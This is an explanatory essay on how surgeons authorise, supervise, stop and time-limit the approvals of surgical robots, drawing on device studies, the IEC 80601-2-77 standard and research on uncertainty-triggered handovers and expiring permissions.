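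The surgeon has to know whether the permission is on, and coloured lights on the Maestro's arms help with this. *First human surgery using a surgical assistance robotics device for laparoscopic cholecystectomies* describes the version that surgeons first used on patients, before ScoPilot, in which the lights showed whether an arm was idle, moving with an instrument or holding still.

Other camera systems let the surgeon choose between rules. *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* describes a research system on the da Vinci in which the surgeon used a foot pedal to switch between two ways of following the instruments. One kept the picture centred on either the right or the left instrument, whichever the surgeon preferred.

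Standing permission suits a camera because the surgeon notices a bad movement at once and can usually reverse it, but it would be a poor fit for a cutting tool. A camera can still cause harm if the picture swings away while the surgeon is cutting near an artery, because the surgeon briefly can't see where they are cutting.

Evidence about the Maestro is encouraging but reveals little about ScoPilot. Azagury and colleagues compared 54 gastric bypass operations that two surgeons performed with the robot to 54 similar ones they performed without it. The operations took 62.9 minutes on average with the robot and 75.9 without. The paper reports this as a 19.3% reduction, but those averages give 17%. Two patients had complications in the Maestro group and four in the other, too few to tell whether the complication rates differ. The paper does not report how often the surgeons turned on ScoPilot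 or overrode it, so the time saved may have come from the arm that held the tissue instead.

A standing permission can also come to cover more without the surgeon doing anything. The FDA (2025) cleared an updated Maestro in June 2025, together with a plan for future changes to ScoPilot. Under this plan, the company may retrain the software on new data and teach it to recognise cautery hooks, which burn through tissue, without applying for another clearance. It must test the changes to the same standard, and users receive a release note and a new manual when a company employee installs the update. The same command then lets the camera follow a kind of tool it couldn't follow before, and a surgeon who skips the release note may not know this.

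### Where sign-off fails

A surgeon can carefully examine and approve a plan that is based on a bad registration. The main defence is for the surgeon to touch independent points before the robot starts. In a knee replacement, the surgeon can also measure the first cut surface with the probe before allowing the next cut. This checks all the earlier steps, including the control file that nobody read, but by then the robot may already have made one bad cut. In Aquablation, the surgeon relies more on watching the live ultrasound, which would show the jet working outside the marked area.

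A display can omit something the surgeon needs to see. The AquaBeam's surgeon plans in a cross-section and a lengthwise view, so the plan will miss a bulge in the prostate that lies outside both views unless the surgeon moves the probe to look for it. A camera that keeps one instrument centred may leave another out of view. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, describes Covidien software that addresses this by marking on the screen where an instrument left the picture.

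Makers are supposed to find such gaps through human factors testing, in which they watch people use the device. Both the HYDROS and ScoPilot went through usability or human factors tests before clearance. Such tests can reveal that users misread a screen, but they are less likely to reveal that a surgeon has stopped reading it by the two-hundredth operation.

Approval by habit is the hardest failure to prevent because the robot cannot distinguish a careless approval from a careful one. Agler warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is well documented across AI in healthcare. Agler also warns that people who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing. FirstAssist AI could encourage both problems. If its four landmarks are right in nearly every patient, a surgeon will have little reason to examine them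 closely in the next one.

Asking for more approvals doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose a robot proposes n steps, each one is wrong with probability p, and the surgeon catches a wrong step with probability d. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one wrong step gets through is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. With 50 steps, a 1% error rate and a surgeon who catches 90% of errors, that chance is about 5%. If 50 routine requests tire the surgeon so much that they catch only half of the errors, it rises to about 22%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a robot should ask for approval at the few steps the surgeon might actually reject.

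Some checks against approving out of habit are easy to add. The surgeon could place the landmarks before seeing the software's version, so that any disagreement stands out. A training simulator could include plans with deliberate mistakes and record how many the surgeon catches. The HYDROS accepts authorisation only on the surgeon's screen, which is a sensible guard against the wrong person approving, but it doesn't stop the surgeon from approving without looking.

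Agler's suggested safeguards for autonomous functions are human factors, bench and accuracy tests, animal and clinical studies, and validation of the algorithm. A company does most of this before selling the device. Good results make a wrong proposal rarer, but a surgeon can't use them to tell whether the proposal on the screen is wrong.

### Approving an outcome

These checks are easier when the surgeon can look at a plan. A robot that follows a plan has its positions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ set before it starts. A robot with a learned policy has only a rule, π, that turns each observation oₜ into the next action, aₜ = π(oₜ). The next observation depends on how the tissue responds, so the full path doesn't exist when the surgeon gives permission. The software could simulate a likely path and draw it on the screen for the surgeon to approve, but the robot's actual path might differ.

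The surgeon can still approve an outcome. In *ArthroCut*, the cutting planes are planned before the operation, and the model receives them as input together with the scans, the camera picture and the tracked positions of the bones. The model generates its commands as the operation proceeds. A surgeon could inspect the six planes and approve them as the intended result without knowing how the robot would move to produce them.

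An approval of this kind must limit how the robot produces the surfaces, because it could cut all six perfectly and still cut a ligament in the process. If the robot follows a complete path, the surgeon or the software can check beforehand whether the saw goes near the ligament. When a policy controls the robot instead, the approval has to specify the forbidden regions and the largest permitted forces, and something other than the policy has to enforce them.

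The surgeon's sign-off also has to define success precisely. In seven trials on an artificial knee, *ArthroCut* had a success rate of 86%. A trial counted as a success if the robot made all six cuts and the distance between the actual and planned surfaces, averaged over the six planes, stayed within a set tolerance. This average can hide one bad cut. If the tolerance were 1 millimetre, five perfect cuts and one that was 5 millimetres off would average 0.83 millimetres and pass. A surgeon approving an outcome should therefore set a tolerance for each surface, because the implant has to sit on all of them. The average may still be a fair way to compare models in a laboratory.

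Some outcomes are hard to check during the operation. A surgeon can measure a cut bone within a minute, but may not learn whether a tumour came out whole until a pathologist has examined it. Surgeons can reject a bad plan before the robot touches the patient, but they can only discover a bad outcome after it has happened. They can limit the damage by approving the six cuts one at a time and measuring each surface before allowing the next, so that a faulty policy spoils one cut instead of six.

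## Keeping control while the robot moves

A surgeon who has authorised a cut may need to withdraw the authorisation while the robot is making it autonomously. Engineers therefore add controls that let the robot move only under certain conditions, and they rely on a person to stop it when those controls fail to detect a problem.

### Sensors, pedals and boundaries

Even a teleoperated robot checks that the surgeon is there. The da Vinci's console has a sensor at the viewer that detects the surgeon's head. If the surgeon looks up to speak to the anaesthetist, the instruments lock in place. After looking back in, the surgeon has to match the grip of the hand controls to that of the instruments before the instruments follow again. Otherwise an instrument could open and drop the tissue it was holding.

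Many surgical robots use pedals to keep the surgeon in control during movement. *Computer- and robot-assisted Medical Intervention* (2009) explains that designers turned to foot pedals and voice control because surgeons have to stay sterile and can't easily use an ordinary keyboard. Some pedals only start a movement, but a hold-to-run pedal has to stay down the whole time, so the robot stops if the surgeon steps away or collapses.

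Hold-to-run controls detect that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention. A surgeon can keep a foot on the pedal while reading a different screen. People also sometimes clench when startled instead of letting go, so makers of industrial robots use a three-position switch, which allows movement only while the operator squeezes it lightly and stops the robot if they let go or grip hard.

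The Mako's arm pushes back when the surgeon guides the saw to the boundary of the planned region. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, compares robots of this kind to the lane-keeping system in a car. A simple way to program such a boundary is to treat it as a stiff spring. If the tool goes a distance d past the boundary, the motors push back with a force F = k·d, where k is the stiffness. As an illustration, with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon pushing with 30 newtons would move the tool 1.5 millimetres past the boundary. A designer can allow for this by placing the boundary slightly inside the true limit.

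A boundary is one of the best controls available because it works continuously and doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. But it protects only what the plan marks. If the plan leaves out a ligament inside the permitted region, the arm won't stop the saw from cutting it.

Watchdog timers handle failures that a person would notice too late. The controlling computer sends the robot a signal at short, regular intervals, and the robot stops if the next signal doesn't arrive in time. If the timer waits for a time w and the tool moves at speed v, the tool travels at most v·w before the stop begins. A shorter wait reduces this distance, but one that is too short will stop the robot over harmless delays.

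An emergency stop should stay on until somebody deliberately clears it. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this logic for a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over instruments in simulated operations. Its software checks for abnormal forces, excessive joint speeds and persistent shaking. Any of these faults triggers the stop, which then stays on until an outside recovery signal arrives. The signal can't restart the robot while a fault is still present.

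The same robot responds more gently during handovers. If the surgeon moves unexpectedly, the robot backs away, then resumes by itself once a vision model classifies the situation as safe. Resuming automatically is reasonable when passing a syringe, but it would be much harder to justify for a robot with a blade inside a patient, whose condition may have changed during the pause.

### What the safety standard requires

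IEC 80601-2-77 is the first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots. IEC published it in July 2019 and issued a consolidated version in November 2023. A second edition is in draft.

The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment". Regulators had objected to the word "robot" because they felt it implied the machine performed the surgery. The working group agreed that the equipment only assists, and that the surgeon keeps "some level of control or supervision".

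The public preview of the 2019 edition lists two requirements for essential performance, meaning performance that safety depends on. The risk must stay acceptable if either the information needed for the operation, such as the camera picture, or the robot's control over an instrument's movement degrades.

The standard also defines a "protective stop", which halts movement to reduce a risk but leaves the system able to resume. This is distinct from an emergency stop. A person or the software can trigger it, and the manufacturer can link it to switching off the instrument's energy if the risk requires it. An annex gives equations for the system's overall stopping performance and for minimum distances.

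In *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, Chinzei (2019) describes the draft standard, for which he was project leader. The general standard for medical electrical equipment already accepted "continuous activation", in which the main surgeon constantly watches the equipment and reacts to danger, as a protection against trapping somebody in a machine. During keyhole surgery, though, the surgeon is looking at the endoscope picture and can't see the arms moving outside the patient. The draft therefore lets an assistant surgeon or a nurse watch the arms and react. For surgeon-controlled keyhole robots, Chinzei makes the operators responsible for continuous monitoring and says the machine must stop quickly.

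According to the Johner Institute, the requirements also include force and speed limits, protection against unintended movement, and correct alignment between the surgeon's controls and the instruments.

The standard has no requirements specific to robots with some autonomy. According to Chinzei, the field needed more experience before putting such requirements into a mandatory standard. Makers therefore have detailed rules on stopping a robot but largely have to work out for themselves how a surgeon should supervise one that acts alone. This omission was understandable in 2019 but will be harder to defend if the second edition repeats it.

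### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot is usually safe in a factory but can be dangerous in surgery. The patient is still breathing and may be bleeding or have an artery clamped, and the robot may be holding something important. A safe state is what the robot does when permission ends, and there are three main options.

| Safe state | When it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
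| Hold still | A cutter has stopped beside a bone, or a camera is in position | The patient breathes or coughs, and tissue pulls against a rigid instrument |
| Cut off energy | A saw, water jet or electric cutting tool is running | A blood vessel is only half sealed, or an arm without brakes sags when its motors lose power |
| Withdraw | The instrument is free of tissue and the team needs to reach the patient | The instrument is gripping or has pierced something, and tears it on the way out |

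Holding still is often the best default because it requires no new decisions about where to move. A robot using a tool that cuts with heat or electric current also needs to shut off the energy at the same time, since a live tool can keep burning the tissue it rests against. If the tool is sealing a vessel, however, it may be safer to complete the seal.

A robot has to withdraw its instruments in the right order. The kidney robot described below ends a normal operation by retracting its cutting arm, then releasing the suction that holds the tumour, and then moving the suction arm away. If it moved the suction arm before releasing the suction, it could pull on tissue that was still attached.

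The right safe state can change during a task. A robot stitching bowel can hold still before the needle enters, but once the needle is halfway through, a surgeon has to either finish the stitch or back the needle out along its curve. Before authorising the task, the surgeon should know what the robot will do if it has to stop at each stage.

Stopping also delays the operation. When surgeons remove a kidney tumour, they usually clamp the blood supply, and damage to the kidney increases the longer it goes without blood. Bleeding is more urgent. Johner Institute suggests that an autonomous system might sometimes react to acute bleeding faster and more precisely than a person, in which case waiting for a human decision could itself be unsafe. This argument is fair in principle, but removing the surgeon from that decision would first require evidence that the robot can control bleeding.

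### When a remote surgeon loses the connection

In *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, Kelly (2026) reports that companies are preparing for telesurgery, in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient. One of them, XCath, makes a robot for operating inside blood vessels.

If the connection fails completely, a watchdog on the patient's side detects that commands have stopped arriving, and the robot can hold still. A surgeon in the room then has to take over, and needs to be sterile, trained on the robot and able to finish the operation by hand, because the connection may not come back. If a catheter is inside a brain artery, holding still gives the local team some time, but they can't wait for long because the catheter may be blocking blood flow.

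A partial connection failure can be worse than a complete one, because if the video freezes while commands still get through, the surgeon may go on moving instruments without seeing where they are. The robot should therefore stop when the connection fails in either direction. Delay causes a milder version of the same problem. If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres per second and the surgeon sees it a quarter of a second late, it has moved five millimetres further than the picture shows.

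When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands that were stuck in the network, and the surgeon should have to re-engage the controls, as they do after looking away from a da Vinci. If the robot resumed following the surgeon's hands immediately, the instruments could jump to wherever the hands had moved in the meantime.

A robot with some autonomy could finish a short step by itself after losing the connection. This might be the safest option when a needle is halfway through tissue, as long as someone in the room is watching and can stop the robot.

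### How much time a supervisor has

The time available to stop a robot before it does harm depends on how far the tool is from the thing it must not touch, and how fast it is moving:

time available = safety margin ÷ tool speed

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (September 2026) describes a robot that cuts out kidney tumours with a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue. Its tool moves through tissue at no more than 2 millimetres per second. If the tool turned straight towards the tumour at full speed, the supervisor would have 3 seconds to stop it before it reached the tumour.

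In that time the supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to stop, and reach the control, and then the robot has to halt. If noticing and deciding take 1.5 seconds and acting takes another half a second, the tool moves 4 millimetres. That leaves 2 millimetres of margin, or none if the plan was already 2 millimetres too close to the tumour.

The faster the robot moves, the less time a person has to intervene. Close to tissue but not touching it, the robot may move at 5 millimetres per second, which would take it across a 6-millimetre gap in 1.2 seconds. In open space it may move at 60 millimetres per second and would cross the same gap in a tenth of a second. No person can react that fast, so software has to check for collisions during those movements.

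Tissue moving towards the tool at speed u also reduces the time available to the margin divided by v + u. A kidney drifting towards the tool at 4 millimetres per second would cut the 3 seconds to 1.

Designers can allow more time to react by slowing the tool, but halving the speed doubles the time spent cutting. A warning from a vibrating handle might also save a useful fraction of a second, because people react faster to touch than to sights or sounds, according to Johner Institute.

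### Removing tumours from model kidneys

The robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* has two arms. One carries a depth camera and a needle that cuts with electric current, and the other holds the tumour with a suction cup. The researchers tested it in simulated open surgery on hydrogel models based on the CT scans of four patients with kidney tumours.

The robot first cuts a ring about 10 millimetres deep around the tumour. It then lifts the tumour and cuts underneath it in steps of about 3 millimetres. Before each cut, the camera records the visible surface, and a neural network estimates the positions of the tumour, the margin and the rest of the kidney, including hidden parts. The researchers trained a separate network for each patient on thousands of simulated versions of that patient's kidney, stretched and partly cut.

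Four safeguards, which the paper calls interlocks, keep people in control:

| Interlock | Who or what operates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cut-off | An assistant disables outside control on the arms' handset, or unplugs the cutting tool | The arms reject new commands and hold the tools still; pulling the plug ends the cutting current |
| Software halt | The supervisor shuts down the motion program | A watchdog applies a controlled stop within 0.002 seconds on the cutting arm and 0.008 seconds on the suction arm |
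| Speed limits | The controller, at all times | The tools move at no more than 2, 5 or 60 millimetres per second, depending on how close they are to tissue |
| Plan approval | The supervisor, before every cut | The cutting arm doesn't move without approval; a rejection sends the system back to take a new picture |

The software halt works even while the planning software is busy. At 2 millimetres per second, the needle moves only 0.004 millimetres before the stop begins, so nearly all the delay is the time the person takes to react.

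The weak point is that the software can't control the cutting current, so an assistant has to switch it on and off by hand. If the supervisor halts the arms in the middle of a cut, the needle could stay live in the tissue until the assistant turns off the current. Both people therefore have to act at nearly the same moment to stop the robot safely. A product for use on patients would need to link the arm stop to the current shutoff, as the protective stop in the IEC standard allows.

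In a first experiment, the researchers checked the network's estimates against CT scans at 16 stages of deep cutting. The network's estimate of the tumour's centre was off by 2.1 millimetres on average, compared with 6.3 millimetres for a simpler method that assumed the tumour kept its shape and moved with the suction cup.

The researchers then compared three ways of removing the tumour. The robot operated on each patient's kidney model twice with a new picture before every stage, and once with only one picture, at the start. A urological surgeon also operated on each model once by hand, choosing the margin they would use on a real patient.

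| | Robot, repeated pictures | Robot, single picture | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tumour removed with no tumour at the cut surface | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average margin | 6.6 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Thinnest part of the margin, on average | 2.2 mm | none (tumour punctured) | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average duration | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

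The robot made 77 cuts without cutting into a tumour when it worked from repeated pictures. When it used a single picture, it punctured the tumour in three operations, and the supervisor aborted the fourth because the needle came too close to the suction cup. The only major difference between the two versions was whether the robot updated its picture, so this is strong evidence that a plan for soft tissue goes out of date while the robot carries it out.

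The comparison with the surgeon is weaker because it involved only one surgeon, who used different instruments and had no 6-millimetre target. According to the paper, it can't establish that either the robot or the surgeon was better. The robot left a thicker, more even margin, but it removed more than twice as much kidney tissue and took over three times as long. Much of the extra time went on moving the arm between taking pictures and cutting.

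Unlike real kidneys, the models also had no blood flow and didn't bleed. The researchers plan to test the robot on live pigs next.

The supervisor's log shows no collisions or emergency halts in the eight successful operations. The suction cup lost its grip three times, always on the same patient's model, and somebody had to re-engage it by hand. The supervisor also asked for a new plan 20 times, with eight requests in one operation and none in two others. If each request followed one rejected plan, the supervisor saw 97 plans and rejected about one in five. A robot that needs this much correction can be very useful, but the robot and the supervisor achieved the perfect score together.

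Most of the bad plans came from errors in separating the kidney from its background in the camera picture. The software trims the edges of the kidney in each picture to remove false points. When the researchers left out this step in a separate test, the average error in the tumour's position rose from 2.1 to 13.2 millimetres. A supervisor has a reasonable chance of spotting a 13-millimetre error on the screen but would probably miss a 2-millimetre one.

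### Whether people can supervise well

The 3-second window only helps if the supervisor can see that something is wrong. In this operation that is often impossible, because healthy tissue hides the tumour during the deep cuts. In the single-picture operations, a human supervisor with a working stop control didn't prevent the three punctures, which were the outcome that mattered most. The supervisor wasn't necessarily careless, because the researchers wanted to see how that version performed and had given the supervisor no way to request a new picture.

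Few studies have directly measured how well surgeons supervise autonomous robots. The kidney study counted the supervisors' interventions but did not time them, so nobody knows whether 3 seconds would have been enough. The supervisors also knew they were testing an experimental machine, which probably made them more alert than a surgeon would be during routine surgery.

Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar watching, and found that they missed more of them after about half an hour. A surgeon supervising a robot has more to look at, but as the robot improves, the job becomes more like Mackworth's task, because the surgeon watches for a long time while almost nothing goes wrong.

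Driving simulator studies offer some evidence on takeover time. People warned by an automated car usually take a few seconds to resume control, and some take much longer. They already know how to drive and have a steering wheel in front of them, whereas a surgeon may have to walk to a console, align the controls to the instruments and work out what the robot was doing. But a surgeon can often stop the robot and then think, which a driver on a motorway can't do.

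Supervisors can also lose situational awareness, an accurate sense of what the machine is doing and what will happen next. Chinzei connects this with the aviation accidents that IEC warned about, and thinks medical devices could face the same problem as they become more autonomous. Teleoperation can cause a similar problem. According to Johner Institute, a surgeon at a separate console can't see the whole patient and finds it harder to talk to the team, especially the anaesthetist. The institute also warns that surgeons who don't fully understand what the AI does may react incorrectly or too late. These warnings are based on expert judgement, not measurements from operating rooms.

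Automation bias is a separate problem from inattention, because an attentive supervisor may see an error and still accept the robot's plan. Rejecting one plan in five probably protects against this bias by regularly reminding the supervisor that the robot can be wrong, but that protection would fade as the software improved.

Sharing the work can help. Letting a nurse or assistant watch the arms, an idea from the IEC standard, gives each person less to follow, as long as everyone knows who is watching what.

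### Robots that request help

In most of the systems described so far, the supervisor decides when to step in. This is demanding because they have to watch constantly and predict what the robot is about to do. Another approach is for the robot to signal the supervisor to take over when its software has low confidence in its output.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot, which had to pull a piece of meat into a target shape. The researchers trained five neural networks on the same simulated data, each starting from different random settings. Each network outputs a movement, and the robot uses the average. When the five outputs differ widely, the situation is probably unlike the training data.

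The amount of disagreement turned out to be a poor predictor of failure. The change in disagreement at the start of the task worked much better. If Var(p₀) is the spread of the proposed positions at first and Var(p₁) is the spread one step later, the signal is

u = Var(p₁) − Var(p₀)

The spread usually fell sharply when the robot was going to succeed, and fell less when it was going to fail. The researchers used 30 trials to set a threshold of −0.310 for u, and the robot handed over to a person if u was above that. They set a threshold for rotation in the same way.

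The networks needed this kind of check. They succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled their training, but in only 1 of 15 trials with an awkward grip, an unfamiliar shape or a task that required several different movements.

The main test had 40 trials, half on chicken and half on beef. The robot would have failed in 21 of them without help.

| Signal that triggers a request | Failures caught, of 21 | False alarms, of 19 | Total requests, of 40 |
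|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Either one | 20 | 9 | 29 |

With the position signal, the success rate of the robot and the person together rose from 47.5% to 95%. The thresholds set on chicken worked on beef without adjustment. The paper reports that the robot could work autonomously in about 79% of trials, but this figure covers only the 19 trials in which it didn't need help. Across all 40 trials, it worked alone in 17, or about 43%.

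The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Thompson and colleagues count a missed failure as one failure and a false alarm as q failures, where q is the chance that the distraction causes a failure somewhere else. Over the 40 trials, this gives a total of 2 + 4q for the position signal alone and 1 + 9q when either signal can raise the alarm. Using either signal is therefore better only if q is below 0.2. It is probably far below that for a surgeon with one patient and nothing else to do, but it could be higher for a surgeon who is operating with one hand while the robot uses another arm.

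The researchers tried something close to this in ten further trials, in which a person controlled the left arm and the robot controlled the right. Only one trial required help, and the rotation signal triggered a single request, in that trial. The position signal triggered seven requests, six of them unnecessary. All the trials succeeded, but a threshold that works for one task can trigger unnecessary requests in another.

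False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the main test, where about half the trials were heading for failure. If a robot failed in only 2% of tasks and the position signal kept the same error rates, then in 1,000 tasks the signal would catch about 18 of the 20 failures but raise about 207 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, and surgeons might well start dismissing them.

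| | The person decides when to take over | The robot requests a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the person | Constant watching | Being available and able to respond quickly |
| Good at catching | Problems that are visible but unfamiliar to the software | Uncertainty that is invisible from outside |
| Typically misses | Hidden errors, and anything during a lapse of attention | Mistakes the software makes with confidence |
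| Main cost | Tiredness and slow reactions | Interruptions that turn out to be unnecessary |

The two approaches fail in different ways, so a surgical robot should have both. In the main test, the robot missed two failures when it used the position signal. A person who had stopped watching because they relied on the robot to call for help would have missed them too. The kidney researchers suggest such a combination, in which their network's uncertainty would automatically trigger a new plan before the supervisor sees a bad one.

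A robot's request for the surgeon to take over is most useful when it comes early. Thompson and colleagues' robot checks its signal after the first step of the movement, when little has happened to the tissue. This avoids the 3-second problem, because the robot can hold still while the surgeon takes over. An early check gives less protection against trouble that develops later, such as tissue that starts to tear halfway through the movement.

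A surgeon who takes over may move or cut the tissue before handing control back. The robot would then resume work under an authorisation that the surgeon gave for tissue in a different state. In the main test, the robot never had to resume because the person finished the task after each takeover. Thompson and colleagues plan to study handovers in both directions and when people feel confident about returning control.

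## Why an authorisation should expire

An authorisation can go out of date even if nobody takes over from the robot. A surgeon approves an action based on what they know at the time about the patient's anatomy, the robot and its instruments, and who will be watching. Any of these can change before the robot starts or while it is moving, and if the change is large enough, the approval no longer fits what the robot is about to do.

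A validity window is the period or set of conditions within which a robot may act on an authorisation. When the window closes, someone has to check the situation again before the robot continues. Without a window, the robot would continue even if the authorisation no longer fitted the situation, and people could easily miss the problem. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a machine that keeps operating with high confidence while its model of the world is wrong. The review lists checks for out-of-date information among the conditions a robot should meet before it moves.

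### What changes, and by how much

Registration drift is one of the better-measured changes. Brain surgeons use navigation systems that show an instrument's position on a scan, and these depend on the same kind of registration as a robot. Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013), in *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, checked the registration at set points during operations on 55 patients. The average error was 2.9 millimetres at the start and increased as the operations went on.

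| Event or time | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attaching the surgical drapes | 2.7 mm |
| Attaching skin retractors | 1.2 mm |
| Opening the skull | 1.0 mm |
| 30 minutes of surgery | 1.3 mm |
| 5.5 hours of surgery | 4.4 mm |

The rows can't be added together because the team measured from more than one reference point. Between 0.5 and 5.5 hours, registration error grew by about 0.6 millimetres an hour. Attaching the drapes added as much error as four hours of this drift. A surgeon who checks the registration before draping and approves a plan afterwards is relying on a check that is probably out of date.

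Bone can be much steadier. *Computed tomography and structured light imaging guided orthopedic navigation puncture system* reports that the skeleton drifted by about 0.25 millimetres between the start and end of a navigated puncture. Surgeons can also hold the bone in place. *Active robotics total hip arthroplasty* reports that, in hip replacements with the TSolution One, they put a 5-millimetre pin in the head of the thigh bone and fix it rigidly to the robot's base before registration.

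The brain moves inside the skull even if the registration of the skull stays perfect. *Perspectives in Intraoperative Diagnostics of Human Gliomas* attributes this to tumour removal, gravity, loss of fluid and drugs that change the pressure in the head. It concludes that this shift prevents surgeons from using a preoperative scan to find the inner edge of a tumour.

Breathing is faster but more regular. At 14 breaths a minute, each breath takes 4.3 seconds, and the liver can move a centimetre or more in that time. *Fiberbots* describes an experiment in which a thin robotic fibre destroyed target tissue in a pig. The team had to deal with the ventilator's effect on the abdominal organs before the robot could start. A picture of the liver goes out of date within a second or two, then becomes roughly right again at the same point in the next breath. A limit in minutes is no use here, so the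 robot should act only at a certain point in the breath.

STAR, a research robot that stitches bowel, makes its plan while the tissue pauses between breaths. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise these pauses. The network was right in about 92% of tests on artificial bowel and 90% of samples from pigs. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a robot that relied on the network alone would sometimes plan while the tissue was moving.

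Stitching also pulls the bowel out of shape. After every stitch, STAR takes a new image and compares it with the plan. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres, the robot prompts the operator to start a new round of planning and approval. Otherwise it suggests reusing the existing plan. The approval has no time limit and can last for one stitch or many, depending on how far the tissue moves.

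An approval can go out of date while the robot's registration is still accurate. For example, bleeding can hide the tissue whose appearance justified the approval. STAR may still be able to locate the bowel, because it tracks markers that its near-infrared camera can detect through blood and thin layers of tissue. But the surgeon may not know where the blood is coming from, and might now prefer to deal with the bleeding first.

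An authorisation should expire when the instrument changes. The new tool may be a slightly different length or need its own calibration, and permission to cut with scissors doesn't cover cutting with a hot wire.

Surgeons can also become distracted or hand over to a colleague. The new supervisor may not have seen the plan or know that the first surgeon accepted it only because they intended to watch a particular artery. A hold-to-run pedal can't detect the change, because either surgeon can hold it down. The robot should ask the new supervisor to approve the rest of the task. A surgeon who has been distracted should at least look at the current image before continuing.

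### Four ways to limit an authorisation

| Limit | The authorisation ends when | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A set period has passed | A laser switches off after one minute | Misses changes within the period, and can run out in the middle of a cut |
| Number of uses | The robot has acted a set number of times | One approval for one stitch | A single use can take a long time |
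| Task completed | The robot finishes the stated task | Milling one bone to an approved plan | A delay or interruption stretches the approval |
| Event | Something relevant changes | The bone moves, or the surgeon hands over | Works only if someone or something detects the change |

Designers of software agents, AI programs that act on computer systems with a person's permission, have compared these limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "authorization decay" when a permission becomes out of date, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds. An access token can outlast the task it was issued for, and an action that was acceptable as the first step may be unacceptable as the fiftieth. The paper recommends combining several kinds of limit because a time limit solves only part of the problem.

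A limit on uses is stronger if the approval also specifies exactly what the robot may do. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that run laboratory instruments. For hazardous steps, a person signs a digital token containing a fingerprint of the exact settings, an expiry time and a single-use serial number. The instrument does not run if the agent changes a setting, because the fingerprint no longer matches, or if the instrument's calibration has lapsed. On a surgical robot, a token approving a cut 8 millimetres deep could not authorise one 10 millimetres deep. Nobody has yet tested the design at scale.

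Event limits can also be enforced mechanically. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an approval carries a version number for the circumstances in which someone granted it. When the agent acts, the system compares that number with the current one. If they differ, the system rejects the approval and someone must decide again. A surgical robot could number its registrations the same way. If the team registered the bone again, every approval under the old number would become invalid, and the robot wouldn't have to assess whether the difference mattered.

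The nearest surgical example of a time limit is in laser surgery on the windpipe. The laser can start a fire in oxygen-rich gas, so the ventilator has to pause before it fires, and the patient will suffocate if the pause lasts too long. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) describes a milder version of this problem, in which doctors stop a ventilator for a few seconds to take a sharp X-ray and might forget to restart it. For the laser surgery, *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues, describes a design that gives the laser and the ventilator each a "lease", a timer that starts when the machine enters its risky state and ends that state on expiry, even if no stop command arrives. Neither the laser's firing nor the ventilator's pause may last longer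 than a minute. A supervising computer also withdraws permission if the patient's blood oxygen falls to 92%.

They tested the leases using computers in place of the laser, ventilator and supervisor. A volunteer breathed in time with a display, and a device two metres away produced wireless interference. In an hour of trials with leases, the laser fired 38 times and the system never broke its timing rules. In an hour without them, the laser fired 23 times and the system broke the rules seven times, because stop commands got lost and nothing else ended the pause or the laser emission.

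The best argument for a time limit is that a timer still works when a sensor has missed the problem or a message hasn't got through. But the lease limits only how long the laser may fire, so the surgeon's decision to fire it could still be an old one.

None of the surgical robots or standards described so far is known to set a time limit on a surgeon's approval, though a product manual may contain one. The case for limiting an approval by time or number of uses is therefore inferred from other fields and from Tan and colleagues' emulation. Limits triggered by events have more direct support in surgery, since ROBODOC stopped when its sensor detected that the bone had moved, and STAR prompts for a new approval when the bowel shifts.

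### Calculating a time limit

The following two calculations use invented numbers as illustrations. In the first, the patient's anatomy drifts steadily away from the plan. If the plan leaves a safety margin m, the registration is already off by e, and the error grows at a rate r, the approval lasts for

T = (m − e) ÷ r

If the margin is 3 millimetres, the existing error is 1 millimetre and the drift is 0.5 millimetres a minute, the total error reaches the margin after (3 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the drift adds to the existing error instead of partly cancelling it.

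The four minutes should start when someone last checked the patient's position, which may be well before the surgeon presses the button. The robot also has to finish the cut within that time. If the cut takes three minutes, the surgeon has one minute after the check to approve it.

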